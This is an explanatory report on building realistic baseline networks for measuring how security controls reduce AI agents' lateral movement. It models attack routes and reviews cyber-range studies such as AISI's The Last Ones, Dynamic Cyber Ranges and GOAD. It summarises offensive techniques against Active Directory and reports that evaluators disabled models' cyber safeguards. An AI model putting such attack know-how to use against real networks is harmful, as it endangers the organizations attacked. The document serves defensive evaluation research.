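# Choosing a realistic unhardened baseline network for tests of AI lateral movement

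## What an unhardened baseline network is

A baseline network is the test network a security experiment starts with. To study how far AI systems can spread through a company's computers, researchers build such a network and let an AI attack it. They then add a security measure, let the AI attack again, and take the drop in its success rate as the value of the measure. "Unhardened" means only that the network lacks the measures being tested. The term doesn't specify the network's weaknesses or its other defenses, both of which affect the measured value.

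Suppose an evaluator builds a network of twenty Windows machines and gives an AI agent control of one ordinary employee's workstation. In 16 of 20 runs, the agent gains control of the whole network. The evaluator then changes one setting, so that machines reject file-sharing traffic without a valid digital signature, and the agent fails in all 20 runs of the repeated test. Both results are correct for that network, but a real company might not see a similar drop from the same setting. If the test network had only one route to full control, and that route relied on unsigned traffic, the evaluator's layout guaranteed the drop to zero. A company whose machines already require signatures would gain nothing from the change, and a company with four other such routes might gain very little.

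Two papers report experiments of this form. In *COHORT* (2026), AI agents propose and install security measures on three emulated networks, sized like a small office, a mid-market branch and a multi-department campus. The researchers evaluate each measure alone, rolling it back afterwards, and also add measures one after another to test their cumulative effect. The agents may not add or remove devices, links or services, so every result comes from the researchers' original layout. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds an AI defender, running each scenario first without it and then with it on the same infrastructure. This isolates the defender's effect in the scenario, but repeating the runs on the same infrastructure cannot show how often real companies resemble the scenario.

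### The parts of the experiment

A cyber range is an isolated, simulated network that people or programs can attack without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds several. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the institute's move from public "capture the flag" puzzles to custom ranges. The puzzles lacked realism and showed little of how defenders monitor a network. One of the custom ranges is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

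In these tests, an AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It runs a command, reads the output and decides what to try next, repeating this for hours if necessary without a person directing each step.

The agent begins from a foothold, the first machine or account inside the network that an intruder controls. In most tests, the agent is given this foothold because the test is about what happens next. That is mostly lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine or account to others inside the same network. Intruders move because the first account they obtain usually belongs to an ordinary user and often has no access to the data or systems they want, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) explains in its analysis of 112 security assessments of government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. So they look for accounts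 with more rights, a process known as privilege escalation.

Most companies manage these rights in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, computers and permissions. *Joint Guidance*, from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), describes it as the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks worldwide, and attributes its exposure to permissive default settings, complicated permissions, support for old protocols and a shortage of tools for diagnosing problems. The full guidance, *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (ASD, CISA, NSA, CCCS, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2024), covers 17 common techniques that the six agencies have seen intruders use against Active Directory.

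Active Directory groups accounts and machines into domains. Anyone who holds a domain administrator account can read, change or lock nearly everything in that domain, so many tests count an attack as successful once the agent has obtained such an account.

A hardening control is a setting, product or practice that closes or narrows a route an intruder could use. Examples include requiring signatures on file-sharing traffic, installing security updates promptly, and dividing the network into segments with checks between them.

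### Eight weaknesses that recur

Much of what follows in later sections concerns eight weaknesses. Seven of them are misconfigurations, settings or permissions that give an intruder access without any software flaw; unpatched systems are the exception. Nearly all appear in the list of common problems that NSA and CISA published in 2023, drawn from their assessments and incident responses in large organizations. (NSA is the US National Security Agency.)

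Two of these weaknesses concern traffic between machines. When a Windows computer cannot find another one through the usual directory, it may fall back on older name-lookup protocols that query nearby machines. Any of them can answer, including one that an intruder controls, and a false answer can lead the first computer to send a user's login material to the wrong machine. The second weakness is unsigned file-sharing traffic. Without signatures, the receiving machine cannot verify who sent a message or whether someone altered it, so an intruder in the middle may get into that machine under another user's identity without learning a password. NSA and CISA note that the two weaknesses are worse in combination.

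Two more weaknesses involve passwords. Each Windows machine has its own local administrator account, and where IT staff have given all of these accounts the same password, an intruder who obtains it on one machine can use it on the rest. CISA advises organizations to limit this overlap. The second weakness involves service accounts, which programs use to log in. These accounts often have elevated rights, and an intruder with any ordinary domain login can crack a weak service account password and gain those rights.

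Excessive permissions build up over time as people change jobs, teams merge, and someone who needs access for a week keeps it for years. In one assessment that NSA and CISA describe, the employee who fell for a phishing email had administrative permissions, and the assessment team controlled the domain in less than a business day. *Revealing Critical Security Gaps in Active Directory and Entra ID Environments* (Patton and Metcalf, 2025) still lists nested groups, over-privileged service accounts and too many administrators as problems, but gives no figures for them. Faulty certificate templates are a special case of bad permissions. Active Directory can issue digital certificates that serve as proof of identity, and a template sets who may request each kind. A badly written template lets an ordinary user get a certificate in an administrator's name.

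Unpatched systems contain flaws that the vendor has already released a fix for, and attack code for these flaws is often public. NSA and CISA reported that their teams frequently found unsupported Windows machines missing two critical updates, from 2008 and 2017.

A flat network layout has no security boundaries between ordinary users' machines, production systems and critical systems. This makes the other seven weaknesses more serious. For example, a badly protected server is a much greater risk if every workstation in the building can connect to it. The flat layout alone does not give an intruder an account or password.

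### Three meanings of "no controls"

Evaluators who report results "with no controls" may mean any of three quite different networks.

The simplest unhardened baseline is a default-install network, which keeps the settings its software ships with. It can show how well a product protects a customer who changes nothing, and how much protection one settings change adds. But defaults change between versions. In 2023, NSA and CISA wrote that even the latest version of Windows did not require signed file-sharing traffic. According to Microsoft's *SMB security hardening*, Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025 do require it. If the evaluator in the opening case had built the network from those versions, the control would already have been on and its measured effect would have been zero. Even the version number may not show whether signing is required, since an earlier Microsoft post on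 preview builds exempted incoming connections to Windows Server, so it is safer to check the setting on each machine. Patches change defaults too. Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025) announces that updates from October 13, 2026 change how Windows treats an old login protocol by default. Two networks installed from the same disc can therefore differ if only one has that update.

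Some weaknesses come with the software, such as the old name-lookup protocols and, in earlier versions, unsigned traffic. Others, such as shared passwords, surplus permissions and forgotten servers, build up over years of people running the network. A default-install network is likely to have fewer of these accumulated weaknesses than an ordinary company's network, but also fewer defenses, because nobody has divided it into segments or set up monitoring.

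A deliberately vulnerable network contains weaknesses that its designers planted so that an attack can succeed. It suits tests of whether an agent can carry out a long chain of steps at all, and it can also confirm that a control closes the particular route it is meant to close. The Last Ones, a 32-step range, is one example. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI rightly concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access. It noted that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders instead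 of passive vulnerable systems. Even with defenders, a control's measured effect would depend on how many routes the designers planted as much as on the control itself.

To advise real companies, the evaluator needs a typical network, meaning one whose weaknesses match those measured in a stated group of real organizations. Stating the group is essential because federal agencies, regional hospitals and forty-person law firms have different networks, and a network meant to be typical of all of them would probably not resemble any of them.

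A network without planted weaknesses can still be atypical. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the range has stronger controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route, and that both OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) notes that the network is small and entirely on-premises, with no cloud login services, real users or clutter left by older systems. It is a good test of what an agent can do against careful configuration, but it does not represent a typical company, and AISI does not present it as one.

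A network with every defense missing is not a realistic baseline either, though the evidence for this is indirect. AISI describes the defensive features absent from its earlier ranges as "often present" in real environments, and CISA observes that organizations typically keep critical systems in segments with extra protection. NSA and CISA found their ten problems even in organizations with mature security, so the weaknesses existed alongside working defenses. One organization monitored its individual machines but not the traffic between them. In another, a second login factor delayed the assessment team until an employee gave them the code over the phone. If each of the eight weaknesses were present in 80% of organizations, independently of the others, all eight would occur together in only about 17%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a network neglected in one area tends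 to be neglected in others. But even organizations with all eight weaknesses would still have some defenses running, so a test network with none represents a rarer case.

### The designer's decisions, in order

Each of these choices narrows the ones after it, so the order matters.

1. Write down the question that the result should answer. This decides which of the three kinds of network to build. The remaining steps assume a typical one.

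2. Name the group of organizations that the network represents, by size, sector and dependence on cloud services. AISI itself calls a fully on-premises network unusual today.

3. Decide which defenses stay on. Some may drop out for technical reasons that have nothing to do with realism: in Zero Energy, AISI switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines. The range also ran automated protection on its machines with nobody, human or AI, responding to incidents.

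4. Fix the software versions and the date of the last patch, and record the settings that result.

5. Choose the foothold and the target. In Zero Energy the agent started on a machine with network access but no domain login. An employee's workstation with a valid login is an easier start, and a control that protects logins may look quite different from there.

6. Select the weaknesses from measured data, including how many machines or accounts have each one.

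7. Place them. The same three weaknesses can form one attack path, a chain of accounts, machines and permissions from foothold to target, or three separate paths. Removing one weakness breaks the single chain but leaves two of the three separate paths open.

8. Run the agent before adding any control. Trial runs can expose routes that nobody intended: a mistake in the Zero Energy router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, as AISI had meant them to. They also reveal whether the network suits the agent. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and on a network where the agent always fails, an added control has no success left to reduce.

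## How the starting network changes the measured effect of a control

A control's measured effect depends on which other routes the starting network leaves open. A small probability model quantifies this dependence and helps interpret the few experiments that have measured AI attacks with and without added defenses.

### A model of attack routes

Suppose a network has k routes from the foothold to the target. The agent tries every route, and route i works with probability pi, whatever happens on the others. The agent fails only if all of its routes fail, so its chance of success is:

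success = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pk)

Closing route j takes one factor out of this product. Success then falls by:

fall = pj × the product of (1 − pi) over all the other routes

So the control makes a difference only in runs where route j would have worked and every other route would have failed. A measured fall always depends on both the route that the control closes, described by the first term, pj, and the parts of the network it leaves unchanged, described by the rest of the formula.

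The table gives the results for networks whose routes are all equally easy.

| Open routes | Success if each route works 80% of the time | Fall from closing one route | Success if each route works 30% of the time | Fall from closing one route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 points | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 96% | 16 points | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 65.7% | 14.7 points |
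| 5 | 99.97% | 0.1 points | 83.2% | 7.2 points |

If a network has one attack route that succeeds 80% of the time, closing it cuts the success rate from 80% to zero. If the network has three such routes, closing one cuts the success rate from 99.2% to 96%. An evaluator would call the control decisive on the first network but might not be able to tell its effect from chance on the second.

Harder routes make the differences smaller but don't remove them. If an agent has three routes, each with a 30% chance of success, its overall chance is 65.7%. Closing the routes one after another lowers that to 51%, then 30%, then zero, so three equally good controls appear to reduce success by 14.7, 21 and 30 percentage points. The controls differ only in how many routes were already closed when the evaluator added each one.

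Many controls reduce a route's chance of success without closing it. The model covers these too, because the fall in overall success is proportional to the change in pj. With three 30% routes open, halving the chance of one lowers overall success by 7.35 percentage points, half the 14.7-point fall from closing it.

### Single chains and redundant routes

An attack path usually has several steps, all of which must work. If a path has five steps and the agent completes each one 95% of the time, it reaches the target in about 77.4% of runs. Blocking any one step reduces success to zero. An evaluator who tests five controls separately, one for each step, will therefore credit each with a reduction of 77.4 percentage points. Those reductions add up to 387 points, although success on this network can fall by at most 77.4.

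Designers often build test networks as chains. AISI describes its own ranges as simulated networks whose vulnerabilities form sequential attack chains, starting at initial access. This layout is useful for measuring how far an agent gets, but it is a poor choice for ranking controls because almost any control that breaks the chain will score the same.

Redundant routes distort the result in the opposite direction. On the network with three 80% routes, each control tested alone removes 3.2 points, for a total of 9.6, but installing all three removes 99.2. An evaluator who had decided in advance to drop any control that removes less than five points would drop all three, even though together they block every route.

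Some networks combine the two patterns. If the three easy routes all end in the same administrator's account, that account is a choke point, an account or machine that many attack paths pass through. Protecting it fully would remove all 99.2 points, while a control on any one of the routes to it would still remove 3.2. The designer determines this outcome, possibly without noticing, by deciding where the routes meet.

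A badly chosen baseline network can lead a test to overstate or understate a control's effect. More runs won't correct the error, because they only make the estimate of the effect on that network more precise.

### Ceiling and floor effects

If the agent nearly always succeeds without the control, adding a useful control may barely change the result because other routes remain. This is a ceiling effect. If the agent nearly always fails without the control, adding it can't lower the success rate much, which is a floor effect.

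If an agent has k equally easy routes, each working independently with probability p, closing one lowers its chance of success by p × (1 − p)^(k−1), which is largest when p equals 1/k. With three routes, the largest fall is 14.8 percentage points, when each route works a third of the time. The fall is only 4.5 points at 5% per route and 3.2 points at 80%. An evaluator who wants to compare controls that each close one route needs an agent of moderate ability for that network.

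The same network can produce a floor effect with one model and a ceiling effect with another. On Zero Energy, which AISI ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-5.6 Sol was at the floor, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded so reliably that closing one of several good routes might not have lowered their success rate. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models. Such ranges will probably also be too easy to show differences between controls.

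The route probabilities also depend on how much computing the evaluator allows. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step corporate range and a 7-step industrial one. Each doubling of the amount of computing improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

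Suppose a larger budget raises the attacker's chance of success on every route from 30% to 80%. On a network with three routes, the first control's measured effect drops from 14.7 points to 3.2. On a network with one route, it rises from 30 points to 80. A stronger attacker can make the same control look better or worse, depending on the layout, so results from different agents or budgets are hard to compare even when the network is identical.

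### From one network to a group of organizations

All the figures so far are for networks that have the weakness in question. The fall in attack success in those networks is the control's conditional effect. Someone advising a whole sector needs the population effect, which is the average fall across all networks in the sector, including those without the weakness.

Prevalence, the share of networks in which the weakness is present, connects the two. In networks without the weakness, the control has nothing to close and the fall is zero, so:

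population effect = prevalence × conditional effect + (1 − prevalence) × 0

If 40% of organizations have the weakness and the control lowers success by 14.7 points in those, the population effect is about 5.9 points, assuming the control has no effect in the other 60%. But the control might slow an agent down even in organizations without the weakness, in which case its effect there needs to be measured separately.

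The two effects can lead to different rankings of controls. A control that has a 60-point effect where its weakness exists has a population effect of 3 points if 5% of organizations have that weakness. Another control has only a 10-point effect, but 70% of organizations have the weakness it addresses, so its population effect is 7 points. A designer who plants both weaknesses in one test network will measure effects of roughly 60 and 10 points, and cannot tell from the test alone that the second control would prevent more successful attacks across the group.

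The conditional effect is also an average, because organizations with the same weakness differ in their other weaknesses. Suppose that the weakness is the only route in half of them, that the other half have two additional routes, and that every route works 80% of the time. The control reduces the attacker's success rate by 80 percentage points in the first half and 3.2 in the second, so its conditional effect is 41.6 points. If the evaluator instead tests a single "average" network, with one additional route, the control reduces the success rate by only 16 points. At 40% prevalence, the evaluator would report a population effect of 6.4 points when the true figure is 16.6.

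The safer method is to test on several networks that differ as the real organizations do, then average the results. Because weaknesses tend to occur together, a test network containing only the weakness under test will probably overstate the control's conditional effect.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The model treats each route as a separate draw. Real agents carry their abilities, discoveries and remaining budget from one route to the next.

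Routes tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on the same agent's ability. If an agent follows a hopeless line of reasoning and fails in half of its runs, and each of three routes works 60% of the time in the other half, then each route works in 30% of runs overall. The agent succeeds in 46.8% of runs, compared with the 65.7% predicted by the independent model. Closing one route lowers the success rate by 4.8 points, compared with a predicted 14.7, because the agent usually has another working route in the runs where it can succeed and would fail in the other runs anyway.

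Several routes can also depend on the same discovery. In one undefended session in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent recovered a shared administrator password that let it into six machines it could not enter before. Counting these as six independent routes would be wrong, because a single control on the shared password would have affected all of them.

A limited budget can have the opposite effect. An agent that spends most of its session on a closed route may never reach the open one, which makes the control look more valuable than the model predicts. In *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents treated a refusal by a security control as an ordinary error and mostly repeated the blocked command with small changes until the interaction ended. Each attempt was limited to 40 turns. The same agents might have got past some of the controls if they'd had more turns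 or been more inclined to try other approaches.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, sessions of more than eight hours nearly filled the model's working memory. The software then summarized the earlier record, and the agent lost passwords and network details it had already found, so it repeated work.

The model also leaves out routes that a control can add. In one run of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI defender changed all the passwords in the domain but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the changes. The attacker read a new administrator password there and took over the domain. Changing the passwords still helped, as the attack took about three times as long as it did without a defender.

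These departures don't all act in the same direction, so there is no standard correction. The model is most useful as a warning about what a single success rate can hide.

### Ten identical servers

Part of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows redundancy clearly. The researchers used MHBench, an open-source collection of test networks with 2 to 30 machines. An attacker based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 60 minutes to collect flags, which are planted items that prove access to a machine. With no defender, it collected 67 of 164 flags across eight networks.

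The researchers then chose a 6-machine and a 30-machine network and added AI defenders that worked during the attack. They tried one defender on a single machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with administrative control of all machines. According to the paper's summary, the best arrangements reduced the attacker's success from 100% to 0% on both networks. The detailed results match this for the small network, where the attacker went from capturing all 6 flags to capturing none. On the large network, the attacker captured only 20 of 30 flags without defenders present, so the fall was from 67% to 0%.

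The tests in which a defender guarded a single machine are more informative about baselines. On the small network, guarding one of two web servers reduced the number of flags the attacker captured from 6 to 4. The attacker used the other server, which had the same flaw. The large network had ten web servers with that flaw, and guarding one of them reduced the number of flags from 20 to 18. Guarding one of ten similar employee machines left it at 20 or 21, depending on which model ran the defender. The extra flag is presumably due to ordinary variation between runs.

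The route model would predict these results for a network with ten nearly identical ways in. They don't establish that hardening a web server is a weak control, because at a company with only one exposed server, hardening it might stop the attack.

Placing the defender on a central database machine also had no effect, and the attacker still took 20 flags. The network was designed so that the route to the other databases led through this machine, which made it a choke point for that part of the network. But the attacker never found the connection to the database segment, with or without a defender. The measured effect of zero is therefore a floor effect, and an agent that found the connection could have produced a very different result.

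The scoring is also a problem because the researchers credited the defender with every flag that the attacker failed to capture. When the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, the defender therefore received a success rate of 33%, even though the attacker had captured the same number in the undefended session.

On the large network, the defenders reached zero flags by setting firewall rules that made every server unreachable. The score did not measure whether staff could still use the servers, and the starting network had no staff using them. The experiment therefore shows that cutting all routes stops the attack, but it does not show that a working company could apply the same rules.

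### Two ranges with opposite outcomes

To test more realistic conditions, the same researchers used two networks from a commercial provider, CYBER RANGES. The enterprise range represents a technology company with about 20 machines, reused passwords, and default passwords on network and monitoring equipment. The military range has about 15 machines split between a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls. Defenders had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator passwords. One defender used Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as the attacker, and the other used alias2-mini, a smaller model that organizations can run on their own hardware.

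| Range | No defender | Opus 4.6 defender | alias2-mini defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 11 of 13 machines lost in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 lost in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 lost in 4 h 45 min |
| Military | All machines lost after about 48 hours in several sessions | None lost in 6 h 53 min | None lost in 4 h 39 min |

Judging by the logs, the smaller defender did little to protect the military range, even though it appeared as good as the other defender there. It put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing else, and watched the internal network while the attack took place in the outer one. It never detected the attacker. The researchers credit the result mainly to hardening already in the range, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. On the enterprise range, which lacked that hardening, the smaller defender left the factory passwords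 in place and locked itself out after four hours. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. An evaluator who used only the military range could have recommended a defender that contributed almost nothing.

The size of the fall on the military range is also uncertain, because the undefended attacker had 48 hours in total, while the defended runs lasted five to seven hours. The first undefended session is a closer match for those runs. It lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, and the attacker compromised three machines, all firewalls. On this comparison, the defenders reduced the number of compromised machines from three to none. More time might not have helped the attacker in the defended runs, because the researchers stopped them only after long periods without progress. But the first undefended session also ended well short of a full compromise, and the attacker got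 much further in later sessions.

On the enterprise range, the 11 machines come from the better of two undefended sessions. Several workstations crashed in the other session, which ended with 6 machines, the same number as the run with the Opus 4.6 defender. The crashes are a good reason to prefer the better session, but the comparison depends on very few runs. The increase in time from four to twelve hours may be stronger evidence of the defender's effect than the machine count.

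In June, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) used the same two ranges to test whether AI agents could imitate the habits of known hacking groups well enough to mislead investigators. The attacker was again Opus 4.6, instructed to behave like one of five government-linked groups. Testing each of the five profiles on both ranges against each of two defenders took 20 runs of about six hours each.

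The attackers won all 10 runs on the enterprise range, taking between 2 and 12 machines. On the military range, the researchers recorded all 10 runs as successful defenses or stalemates. The defender lost no machines in nine of them. In the other, the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had finished, and the researchers called this a marginal defense.

The 10–10 score slightly overstates the split. The study defines a compromise as control of the domain or at least three machines taken through lateral movement. In one enterprise run scored as an attacker win, the attacker got no further than two firewalls, after the defender had already changed the domain passwords. That run doesn't meet the definition, and neither does the military run in which the defender lost two machines, but the study counted only the first as a compromise. A stricter count gives the attackers nine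 wins on the enterprise range and none on the military one, which is still a large difference.

In Balassone and colleagues' tests, the starting network mattered more to who won than the attacker's profile or the defender's model did. They conclude that the network's topology, meaning its layout of segments and connections, decided the outcome, but their evidence can't isolate the layout because the ranges differ in several ways at once. The military range has stronger separation between segments, and the attackers there also failed to find usable passwords in most runs. The enterprise range has a flatter layout, and its security tools have factory passwords, which the attackers used in 8 of 10 runs to take over the platform that managed the company's machines.

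The same paper reports that changing those preset passwords was the most effective defensive action across all runs, which would be surprising if layout alone explained the results. Separating the effect of layout from that of the passwords would take four versions of one network: flat or segmented, each with the factory passwords kept or changed. Every run also had a defender, so the study doesn't measure what either defender added.

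The defender's model did affect the extent of the damage. On the enterprise range, attackers took over an average of 4.6 machines against the Opus 4.6 defender and 9.8 against the smaller model. On the military range, attackers did almost no damage, so there was little to compare.

### Defenses against one permitted route

*CyberPersistBench* (September 2026) has the cleanest before-and-after comparison of the four studies, but it measures persistence rather than lateral movement. Persistence means keeping access to a machine after a restart or after the original login stops working. The agent starts with limited access to a compromised machine and must install a harmless test program that survives a series of such disruptions.

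Chen and colleagues ran five agents on 128 tasks, with the built-in defenses off and then on. In more than half of the tasks, the defense checked for a valid signature before anything could be installed. Other defenses restricted which login keys, plug-ins or software containers the system would accept. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The last column of the table is calculated from the numbers of solved tasks.

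| Agent | Defenses off | Defenses on | Fall | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 40.6% | 10.9% | 29.7 points | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% | 27.3 points | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% | 25.0 points | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% | 24.2 points | 70% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% | 13.3 points | 71% |

The defenses seem less than half as effective against Kimi K2.6 as against DeepSeek-V4-pro when the drop is measured in points, but almost equally effective against all five agents when it is measured as a share of initial successes. Kimi K2.6 initially solved only 24 tasks, so its score had less room to fall. Reporting the starting rate beside the drop shows this mild floor effect.

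The percentages are probably similar partly because of how the tests were designed. Each task names the mechanism that the agent must use, and the instructions forbid the agent from moving to other machines or gaining more rights, so every task is in effect a network with one permitted route. If a control blocks about 70% of the attempts on a route and the agent has no alternative, success falls by about 70% for strong and weak agents alike.

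A control reduces overall success less when the intruder has other routes. If three routes each work 40% of the time and a control cuts one route's success rate by 70%, overall success falls from 78.4% to 68.3%, a relative fall of 13%. The 67% to 74% in the table therefore describes how well the controls block the mechanisms they target. They would probably reduce success much less for an intruder who could switch to another mechanism.

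The 128 tasks, drawn from a full collection of 203, also exclude cases for which no standard defense exists in practice. If the defenses did nothing for the other 75 tasks, the fall for GPT-5.6 Sol would shrink from 27.3 points to 17.2 across the whole collection. The calculation is the same as converting a conditional effect to a population effect, but the 203 tasks are not a sample of real organizations, so the 17.2 figure applies only to the benchmark.

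Allowing three attempts also changes the measured effect. Three independent attempts combine in the same way as three independent routes. If all tasks were equally hard, a fall from 40.6% to 13.3% over three attempts would correspond to a fall from about 16% to 5% for a single attempt. The tasks are not equally hard, so these figures are rough, but evaluators who allow one attempt should not expect to measure the same percentage-point drop from a control as those who allow three.

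### Controls tested alone and in combination

*COHORT* tests controls both alone and cumulatively, which is in principle the right way to find redundancy between them. It replays an attack before and after each change and compares the share of attack steps that succeed. A control counts as working if that share falls at all and the machine can still reach the local network and the internet. The connection test excludes the most drastic changes, such as closing every server to all traffic.

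In the full version of the system, 46.7% of 583 proposed controls met this standard. In the cumulative tests, the first four controls lowered the share of successful attack steps by about 52 percentage points, and further controls lowered it almost no further.

The attacker here is a script that takes the same steps every time. It receives a valid login for one machine, and in two of the four scenarios it moves to a second machine that the researchers gave a deliberately weak password. Using the same steps makes the comparison fair, since any change in the result must come from the control. But it also means that the script tests only one route through the starting network, whatever other routes the network contains. Removing a program that the script needs will stop a step, whereas an AI agent might use a different program for the same purpose. The researchers exclude adaptive attackers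 from their claims for this reason.

The scoring can also make a control look more effective than it is, because a control that makes one step fail counts as working even if the attacker still steals the files. Fewer successful steps therefore do not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks, and the 46.7% is not comparable with the success rates in the other studies.

*COHORT* tested controls on networks of very different sizes and found no detectable difference in how often the controls worked: 48.9% on the small network, 48.5% on the medium one and 42.6% on the large one. The script follows the same plan on all three and never explores the additional machines, so a larger network gives it no more routes. The result therefore doesn't show that the starting network is unimportant. An agent that searches for its own route might benefit from the extra machines.

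Hardening individual machines worked in 63.3% of attempts, while filtering traffic at network devices worked in only 5.8%. In many of the failed filtering attempts, the AI had written a sensible rule but put it at the wrong point in the network or in the wrong order. The low figure therefore mostly measures how well the AI placed its rules, and a competent administrator might get a much better result from the same type of control on the same network.

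In *COHORT*, the measured effect levels off after four controls, whereas in the route model the control that closes the last route has the largest effect. They differ because they measure success differently. In the model, success means reaching the target, so closing the last route removes any remaining chance of success. In *COHORT*, each step counts separately, and the researchers suggest that no single control could block any of the remaining steps without cutting ordinary connections. To measure the fifth control's effect against an AI agent, an evaluator would have to let the agent choose its own route through the partly hardened network and record whether it reaches the target.

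## What existing AI test networks start with

An evaluator who wants to measure how well a control works against AI agents can use an existing test network instead of building one. Several research groups have published theirs, and at least one company sells access to its own. But the designers mostly wanted to measure how far an agent could get, and chose the weaknesses for that purpose. To judge whether one of these networks could also serve as a baseline, the evaluator needs to know its size and layout, its weaknesses and who chose them, the number of routes to the target, and the defenses already running.

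### One long chain

AISI's The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. The agent starts with network access and must steal data from a protected internal database. The full attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes the steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential chain. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

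SpecterOps, a security firm that companies hire to attack their own networks, helped AISI design and build the ranges. The firm's *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* includes a note from AISI thanking SpecterOps for its expertise.

Results on the range improved quickly. In April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, as AISI reported. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

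The latest published results come from a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can now download. It finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best results were 6 and 7 completions in 10 attempts. The evaluators had switched off the US models' safeguards.

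The joint assessment lists an intentional attack path among the range's differences from a real network, along with the lack of defenses and of penalties for triggering alarms, which AISI had already noted. An evaluator could add defenders, software and penalties to a copy of the range. The intentional path is harder to change, because without it the network might have no route to the database.

This makes the range a poor baseline for testing most individual controls. As with any single attack chain, an evaluator could largely predict the result from the design documents. For instance, requiring signed file-sharing traffic would look either perfect or useless, depending on whether any step relies on unsigned traffic. Running the agent adds information mainly when it finds a way around the control that the designers didn't foresee.

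The range is more useful for controls that act on every step, such as monitoring. An evaluator could measure how far the agent gets before someone notices and responds. The choice of agent still matters, because an agent with a true success rate of 10%, roughly what Kimi K3 achieved, would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time even with no control in place.

### Many weaknesses on five machines

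Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a practice lab maintained by the security company Orange Cyberdefense. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) describes its full version as five Windows servers in three domains and two forests, which are groups of domains under common administration. The two forests trust each other's logins, with some of the usual checks on that trust switched off.

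His list of ten planted weaknesses includes six of the eight introduced at the start: old name-lookup protocols, unsigned file-sharing traffic, reused passwords, exposed service accounts, excessive permissions and faulty certificate templates. The network also has the seventh, a flat layout, because its five machines share a single segment. The eighth, unpatched software, is not on his list.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, calls GOAD the closest to a real company's Active Directory, compared with test beds that use single machines or software containers. Happe and Cito (2026) chose it for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* because they wanted a "messy" live environment instead of a synthetic one. GOAD has the right kinds of weakness for an Active Directory baseline, but too many for its size. It puts all ten kinds on five servers. A company with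 2,000 machines might also have all ten, but each on only a handful of machines or accounts, so an intruder would have to search for them.

Neither paper counts the routes through the lab, but with this many weaknesses on so few machines, most targets can probably be reached by several routes. If so, tests on GOAD would tend to understate the value of a useful control, whereas tests on The Last Ones would overstate it.

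GOAD also varies somewhat between studies. Happe and Cito used version 3, and dos Santos used version 2. Microsoft had stopped offering one of the tools that the lab installs, so Happe and Cito edited the installation scripts to leave it out. The Windows trial licenses expire after 180 days, so every research group has to build its own copy rather than use a ready-made one. After installation, dos Santos used a checklist to confirm that each planted weakness was active. Anyone comparing a control's effect across two GOAD papers would need to know that both groups had made this check.

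GOAD is deliberately vulnerable as shipped, but it is a good starting point for building a typical network, partly because evaluators can edit its scripts to remove weaknesses that the organizations of interest don't have. They can also add ordinary machines around its five servers. Installation takes two to three hours, and the lab itself needs about 20 gigabytes of memory.

### Networks that software assembles

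Hand-built networks are few, and each reflects its designer's taste. Two projects generate networks by rule instead.

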